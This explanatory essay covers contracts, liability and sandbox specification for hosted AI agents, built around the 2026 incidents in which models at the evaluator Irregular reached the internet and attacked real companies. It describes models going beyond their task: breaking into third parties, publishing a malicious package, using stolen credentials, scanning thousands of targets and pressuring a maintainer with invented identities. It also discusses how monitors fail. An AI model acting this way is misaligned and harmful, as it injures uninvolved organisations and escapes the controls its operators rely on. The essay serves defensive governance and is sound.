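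The strictest rules apply to services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with its licence. An agent that maintains payment software would probably qualify, unlike one that maintains the staff canteen's website.

| Subject | What the contract must contain | Use for a hosted runner |
|---|---|---|
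| Audit | For critical functions, rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator | Checking host patches and the provider's staff access, which the agent cannot test from inside |
| Subcontractors | Whether the provider may subcontract a critical service, and on what conditions | Identifying the sandbox company and the cloud company behind a hosted agent |
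| Incidents | Help from the provider at no extra cost, or at a price agreed in advance | Obtaining the runner's logs and an explanation of them |
| Exit | Return of the bank's data in an accessible format and, for critical functions, an adequate transition period | Recovering session histories, memory stores and snapshots |

An audit right goes beyond a SOC 2 report because the bank can ask its own questions. The rules let banks share audit costs and use existing certificates, but banks cannot rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions. Providers can also propose another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. That exception could matter a great deal for a runner, because an inspector might see several customers' data on one machine.

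More detailed rules from 2025 require providers of critical services to notify a bank of important changes in their subcontractors, so that it can assess the risk and object. A bank that uses OpenAI's hosted harness with another company's sandbox therefore has to track two supply chains, which may both depend on the same cloud company.

The bank must normally notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The 24 hours start only when the bank itself learns of the incident, so if a provider discovers an intrusion and doesn't tell the bank for a month, the bank can meet its deadline even though the regulator hears a month late. The bank should therefore require the provider to report intrusions within a fixed number of hours.

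DORA also requires an exit plan for critical functions. Zeabur's closure after its two breaches shows why a company might have to use one at short notice. Leaving a runner also involves revoking every credential the provider held and getting confirmation that it has deleted its copies. The company would have to trust that confirmation, as it trusts the provider with confidentiality generally.

A company outside finance can use DORA's requirements as a checklist, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them into a contract.

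### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have so far mostly offered voluntary advice on agents. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide it published with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises the guide's advice to build in security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks. The example company could follow this advice by letting its agent diagnose failing tests before giving it permission to change code.

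On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists recommendations such as minimal permissions, single-use machines, and strict allowlists behind a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations often. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm containment before agents resume work and notify the government.

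The practices apply to an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls. NIST treats an action as instructed if an attacker caused it through a prompt injection. A ticket that tricks the example agent into leaking customer details would fall outside the definition, although it would still be an ordinary security incident. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects to this exclusion and to the document's focus on the organisations that train and test agents, since about half of publicly disclosed incidents reached someone else. His company sells security services, but the definition supports his point.

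NIST released ten principles for AI agents' identities on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide. Participants in a NIST workshop stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors, which suggests that existing guidance does not settle how an organisation and its runner's provider should divide the work.

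### Who may be liable to a third party

Suppose an instruction in a ticket leads the example agent to break into a stranger's server from the hosted runner. The stranger cannot sue the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person, but might have a claim against several other parties.

| Party | Argument for liability | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The example company | It launched the agent and chose its permissions | It took reasonable care, and an attacker deceived the agent |
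| The runner's provider | Its egress filter failed, or it ignored signs of an attack | The filter worked, and the customer's settings allowed the traffic |
| The model's developer | It knew the model could behave this way and supplied weak safeguards | The customer used the model carelessly or against its terms |
| The person who wrote the ticket | They caused the attack deliberately | They deny writing it, if anyone can find them |

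In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured party still has to prove the rest of its case, including any lack of care.

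EU data protection law is also fairly clear about who is responsible if the agent leaks the personal details in the tickets. The company is the controller because it decides how to use those details, and the provider is normally its processor. The people affected can claim compensation from either party if it broke its duties and was responsible for the harm. If both were responsible, each can owe the full amount and recover a share from the other.

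The contract between the company and the provider does not restrict a stranger's claim, but it affects who finally pays. Cloud providers often limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the company pays $2,000 a month and owes a stranger $500,000 because the provider's filter failed, it can recover at most

12 × $2,000 = $24,000

from the provider, leaving $476,000 for the company or its insurer. The stranger could also sue the provider directly, and the limit would not apply to that claim.

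The standard of reasonable care is much less clear. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how closely a company must supervise an agent, or whether a runner's provider owes any duty to strangers. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may be the only loss a break-in causes. The main US computer-crime law punishes intentional access without authorisation, but it is uncertain whose intention counts if the company only meant to fix a test and the agent chose the target.

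The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis.

An agent can also cause harm through a service that all the parties use legitimately. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on a public registry during an evaluation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to check them for malware, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. The evaluation ran in an environment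 belonging to an outside partner, Irregular, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised that the machines were connected to the internet. A court might have to divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular, and decide whether the security company should have isolated its scanner better.

An injured party may also struggle to get evidence, because most of the records belong to the companies it might sue. Lowenstein Sandler goes too far in claiming that the companies affected by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did not identify the activity themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. But Hugging Face apparently did not know that the agents were OpenAI's.

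Public investigations may produce some of the missing evidence. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own. The example company can negotiate such a clause with its provider. The stranger in the example has no agreement with the company or the provider, and would have to rely on notification laws or on one of them choosing to report the attack.

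## Why an external boundary is harder to specify than an internal one

A contract between an organisation and its provider can divide only the duties that someone has thought of. In 2026, Anthropic and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, both failed to check that certain test machines were cut off from the internet. The machines were connected, and Claude models used the connection to break into real organisations' systems.

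### Four incidents at one partner

Irregular builds simulated company networks for models to attack, so that a developer can judge before release how much a model would help a criminal. In these exercises, the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Irregular built and ran the environment, and Anthropic supplied the model.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July. It has found four incidents, the earliest from January.

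| Model | What happened in the exercise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model could not abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company | It took credentials and user data and deleted records, although it had recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | The model found instructions to install a package that did not exist | It published a malicious package under that name, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
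| Internal research model | The model could not reach its target | It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

Neither company had tested every route to the internet before the runs or monitored them as they happened. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would often have had time to step in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, which Irregular controlled.

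### What Irregular and its other customers said

Three other developers had incidents at Irregular. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target's name matched a real domain, so the model attacked a real website.

Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison also reproduces. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Meta later added that the test took place in early July and that the model had altered a website's database.

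Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google was the last of the four labs to confirm a case, acknowledging in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. She argues that the four cases are better evidence of how a supplier was managed than of what the four models can do. Her argument seems right about how the models got online, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

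Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one of them depended on a company's name, so the open connection is more likely to be the common cause than any one scenario. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats the developers' announcements as accounts of the same problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of wording its report to make several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

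The two companies also describe the cause differently. Anthropic cites both a "misunderstanding" and a misconfiguration, whereas Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and also cited time pressure. The companies may have agreed on an isolated environment that Irregular then failed to set up correctly, or they may never have really agreed on whether the exercise needed the internet. The published accounts do not establish which happened, and both may have played a part.

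An outside investigation may clarify this. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its transcripts and employees for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's November report on Anthropic covered the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

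### Each party writes half of the specification

A test of this kind requires someone to decide what to tell the model about the internet and whether to connect the machines to it. At Irregular, a different company made each decision.

| | Machines have no internet access | Machines have internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes no internet access | An isolated exercise, as Anthropic's prompts described | The incidents at Irregular |
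| Prompt describes internet access | The model wastes time on connections that fail | A more realistic exercise, which needs strict limits on targets |

Anthropic chose the row and Irregular chose the column, and each choice could be sensible on its own. Irregular explains that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so an open connection would not have been an obvious mistake to someone who looked only at the machines.

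The companies' accounts of the scope show the same problem. Irregular points out that the model's instructions included the internal addresses of its target, and that nobody told it to attack the real domain. Anthropic points out that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search. Both can be true, because giving the model an address for the target does not rule out other places. Irregular could therefore think the scope was clear while the model had no explicit limit.

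Inside one organisation, the same engineer can write the prompt and the firewall rules, and a manager can settle disagreements between teams. Internal teams also make mistakes, but at least one person has the authority to read both the prompt and the rules and change either.

The best remedy is to write the specification once and generate both the model's instructions and the firewall settings from it. A shared file might contain the line `internet: none`, which one program would use to write the instructions and another to set the firewall, so neither party could change one without changing the other. Irregular instead plans a clearer process for recording each exercise's setup and assumptions together with its customers. That should help, but Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and people can easily skip a document they have to fill in by hand under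 such a deadline.

The example company divides the work for its runner in the same way. It tells the agent to install packages only from an approved registry, while the provider maintains the list of hosts that the package manager setting allows. If the provider adds a host to that list, the company's instructions and the network rules no longer match, even though neither party has made an error.

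### The organisation cannot inspect the provider's settings

An employee with the right permissions can read their own company's firewall settings. A customer usually sees only the settings that the provider displays, and has to assume that the provider's machines follow them.

Testing from inside the environment can partly make up for this. At Irregular, trying to contact the organisation's own server before the agent started would probably have exposed the problem, because the container in at least one of the exercises had direct, unfiltered internet access. The test takes seconds, while each of Anthropic's affected runs lasted at least ten hours. It would be much less useful against a hidden route like the one OpenAI's agents found through a package proxy.

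Anthropic also had evidence that it did not use in time. Its research model spent much of its run testing whether the internet it could reach was real. A person reading that transcript would have known something was wrong without seeing any of Irregular's settings. An organisation that cannot inspect the environment should therefore search the agent's transcripts for signs of unexpected access.

A customer is also unlikely to know what has happened to the provider's other customers. On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had delayed its own report until the relevant customers had commented publicly.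 Constantin reports that it had already told the affected developers in late July.

That was considerate towards the affected customers, but it gave the others little information. Between early August and mid-September, a reader of the news could have counted only three of the four affected developers. A company that runs several internal test environments can warn every team on the day it finds a flaw in one of them, but a customer of an outside provider needs a contract that promises such warnings, including for flaws that have so far harmed only other customers.

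### Settings change after the parties agree on them

Even a complete specification can become wrong without anyone editing it. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real business. It missed the little-known domain in this case, but it also warns that a check can go out of date because people register new domains all the time.

A tester could prevent this by registering the invented domain, or by using an ending such as `.test`, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But a model that sees `.test` will probably guess that it is in an exercise, which makes the exercise less useful. Registering the domain is cheap and keeps the exercise realistic.

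The provider decides on other changes, such as updating the sandbox software, altering a default setting or moving its machines to another cloud company. An organisation can control such changes in its own environments. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. A customer could hardly ask a provider to stop all changes for a month, because its other customers need fixes and new features.

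The customer can repeat its tests instead. If a setting changes at a random moment and the company tests every *T* days, the change goes unnoticed for an average of

*T* / 2 days.

With monthly tests, a change goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. If the company tests before every run, a change can go unnoticed for at most the length of a run. The longest of Anthropic's affected runs lasted 34 hours, so long runs also need tests while the agent is working.

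A network test will not detect a new subcontractor, because a sandbox can behave identically on another company's hardware. The customer depends on its contract to require notice of such changes.

### Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance

The Mythos 5 incident shows how far an agent can depart from what its operators expect. To publish its package, the model needed an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. An account required an email address, and the model treated a phone number as necessary to get one. It looked for free phone services, tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. It then found an email provider that did not require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. A list of forbidden actions written beforehand might have included publishing malware but probably not signing up for email.

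Watching for suspicious behaviour is also hard when the task itself is an attack. Irregular notes that existing monitoring tools flag most of the things a model is supposed to do in these exercises. It puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is a real incident, and a monitor catches every incident but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it would raise

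1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101 alarms,

of which one is real. People who see a hundred false alarms for each real one tend to stop looking closely. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives.

An external boundary is only slightly harder to specify than an internal one, because the agent is just as inventive on its owner's machines. The added difficulty is that the knowledge needed to judge an unusual action is split between two companies. The provider knows which systems belong to the exercise, the developer knows how its model tends to behave, and recognising a real problem may require both. Experts within one company can review the transcripts together, whereas two companies first need to agree on who may see them. Irregular now recommends preparing such agreements in advance.

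Nobody can list every action an agent might take, so it is easier to specify where those actions can have an effect. A short allowlist would have stopped both the scan of 9,000 targets and the search for an email provider, even though nobody had foreseen either.

The organisation can also give the agent less reason to search for other routes. Three of the four incidents involved a model that had trouble reaching its target or could not abort its task. The example company's agent might face a similar problem if a test needs a database that the sandbox cannot reach. If told to make the test pass, the agent may delete the test, look for credentials to a real database or try to get around the network limits. The company should check that the sandbox contains everything the task needs, and allow the agent to report that it cannot finish.

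### A statement about the environment is not a control on it

Telling an agent "You have no internet access" does not block its network access. At Irregular, no working control enforced this statement. The false statement may have made matters worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat the real systems it reached as part of the simulation.

How much worse is uncertain. In July Anthropic accepted Claude's written reasoning as evidence of what the models believed, and explained the attacks mainly as an operational failure. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and rerun Mythos 5 from points within it. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. But Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when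 they gave it more clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A more accurate prompt might therefore have prevented some of the attacks but not others.

Telling a model the truth about its environment can also fail to restrain it. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate evaluation. The model attacked a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The effect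 of an instruction therefore depends heavily on the model, so a company that changes models cannot assume that its old instructions will still work.

Within a single company, people can also mistake a statement for a control, but an employee who writes "this machine cannot reach the production database" can check by asking the colleague who configured the network or by trying to connect. With an outside provider, the customer may copy the same sentence from the provider's documentation into its prompt and later into its trust model, where it looks like a fact that somebody has checked.

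The company can guard against this by marking every claim in its prompt about the environment. For each claim, it should write down the mechanism that makes it true and a test that would fail if it were false. If the company can name neither, it should remove the claim or add the missing control.

### Anthropic's practices for partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, then resumed the evaluations. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

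| Practice | What the partner should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation | Settings may change during a run |
| Keys outside | Keep the keys for the model's API (the interface through which programs call it) outside the environment | The agent can still misuse the connection that the keys serve |
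| Trial escape | Ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, then to try to escape under close supervision | A later attempt may succeed where this one failed |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm that the model can complete the exercise in principle | The model may still prefer a route outside the exercise |
| Explicit scope | List permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt | The model may ignore the list |
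| Live monitoring | Give a monitor the scope, and have it alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it | The monitor may miss a violation or react too late |

Verification before every evaluation is the most valuable of these because it would probably have caught the open connection. It also solves much of the problem of changing settings. The trial escape is a search for routes that a fixed list of tests would miss. Anthropic recommends running it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, because the trial could otherwise cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

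Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false. The instruction also gives the monitor a clear rule, because any contact with the internet is a violation, whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

These practices make it easier for two parties to each write half of a specification, because both know the default. They help much less with inspection. The partner verifies its own sandbox, and the published practices do not describe how Anthropic confirms the result, although in July Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers. The practices also do not mention a partner's subcontractors. Some evaluations will still need the internet, and for those Anthropic and the partner will decide together whether they can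 reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

Anthropic has one control that does not depend on the partner's honesty or skill. In the recommended design, the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, so Anthropic can examine each request that reaches the API and stop the agent by refusing the next one. According to Anthropic's own tests, the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Those tests used attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so they are weaker evidence that the filters would block new ones.

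The example company can use the same control if it pays for the model through its own account. Cancelling that account's key prevents the agent from choosing another step, even if the runner's provider does not respond. It does not stop a program the agent has already started, so the company also needs a way to shut down the sandbox.

### The case for external boundaries

An organisation is not necessarily safer on its own machines, even though an internal boundary is easier to specify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI ran, through a package service that it also hosted. The isolation failed even though OpenAI wrote the whole specification, could inspect every setting and controlled every change.

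Anthropic's internal record is also mixed. After the incidents, it searched its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The April freeze had also turned up many faulty training environments. A company can have full access to its own settings and still not check them until something goes wrong elsewhere.

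Outside evaluators have sometimes done well. In July, AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers in its tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That hour does not include any time the activity went unnoticed. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties. That is encouraging, but a first scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did.

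Specialists may also have skills that their customers lack. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads AI work at the startup Von, named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to test models at the highest level, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. He added that developers want independent tests to avoid grading their own work. An internal boundary cannot provide that independence, however well the developer specifies it. An ordinary company, which might have one administrator with many other duties, can similarly benefit from a provider whose team patches kernels and studies escapes full-time.

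A shared provider can also correct an error for everyone at once. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had made the same mistake independently, Anthropic's discovery would not have revealed the others. The drawback is that a single company with only about 35 employees had spread the error to four developers.

Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. The known details support this, since the models used an open connection and did not have to break through a barrier. Most of the remedies above cost little compared with building a secure runner, so a customer may be able to make up for a poor specification more easily than for poor isolation.

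### Harder to specify, but not always less safe

A boundary can fail because the parties specified the wrong thing, or because the barrier does not do what they specified. Using an outside provider seems to make the first failure more likely, but it may make the second less likely if the provider is better at isolation than its customer.

Suppose the example company has a 2% chance of a serious specification error if it hosts the runner itself, and a 6% chance that the barrier fails even with a correct specification. With a specialist provider, those chances are 5% and 1%. The probability of at least one failure is one minus the probability of avoiding both.

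| Who runs the sandbox | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 − 0.98 × 0.94 | About 8% |
| A specialist provider | 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 | About 6% |
| A specialist provider, after joint checks reduce specification errors to 2% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 | About 3% |

With these invented figures, the external boundary is harder to specify but safer. If the company could isolate code as well as the provider, with a 1% chance of failure, its own runner would have a total risk of about 3%. The company's runner would then be the better choice unless the joint checks worked.

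The incidents are not enough to calculate real figures, because Irregular counts incidents per advanced simulation, OpenAI's agents worked together in one large break-in, and nobody has published comparable totals for internal and external environments. The incidents also don't show that internal and external environments each fail in their own way. OpenAI's case fits a failed barrier, since its agents had to exploit unknown flaws, and Irregular's fits a failed specification, since its environment was simply open. But Anthropic's internal misconfigurations were specification failures within one company, and Vercel's barrier broke even though Vercel is an external provider.

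The argument that external boundaries are harder to specify therefore rests more on the division of knowledge and authority between provider and customer than on accident counts. The provider can change settings the customer cannot see, and may never read the prompts the customer changes. A company with a strong security team has good reason to avoid that division by running its own sandbox. If the example company has nobody to patch the host, it would probably do better to keep its provider and spend a day writing the specification with them.
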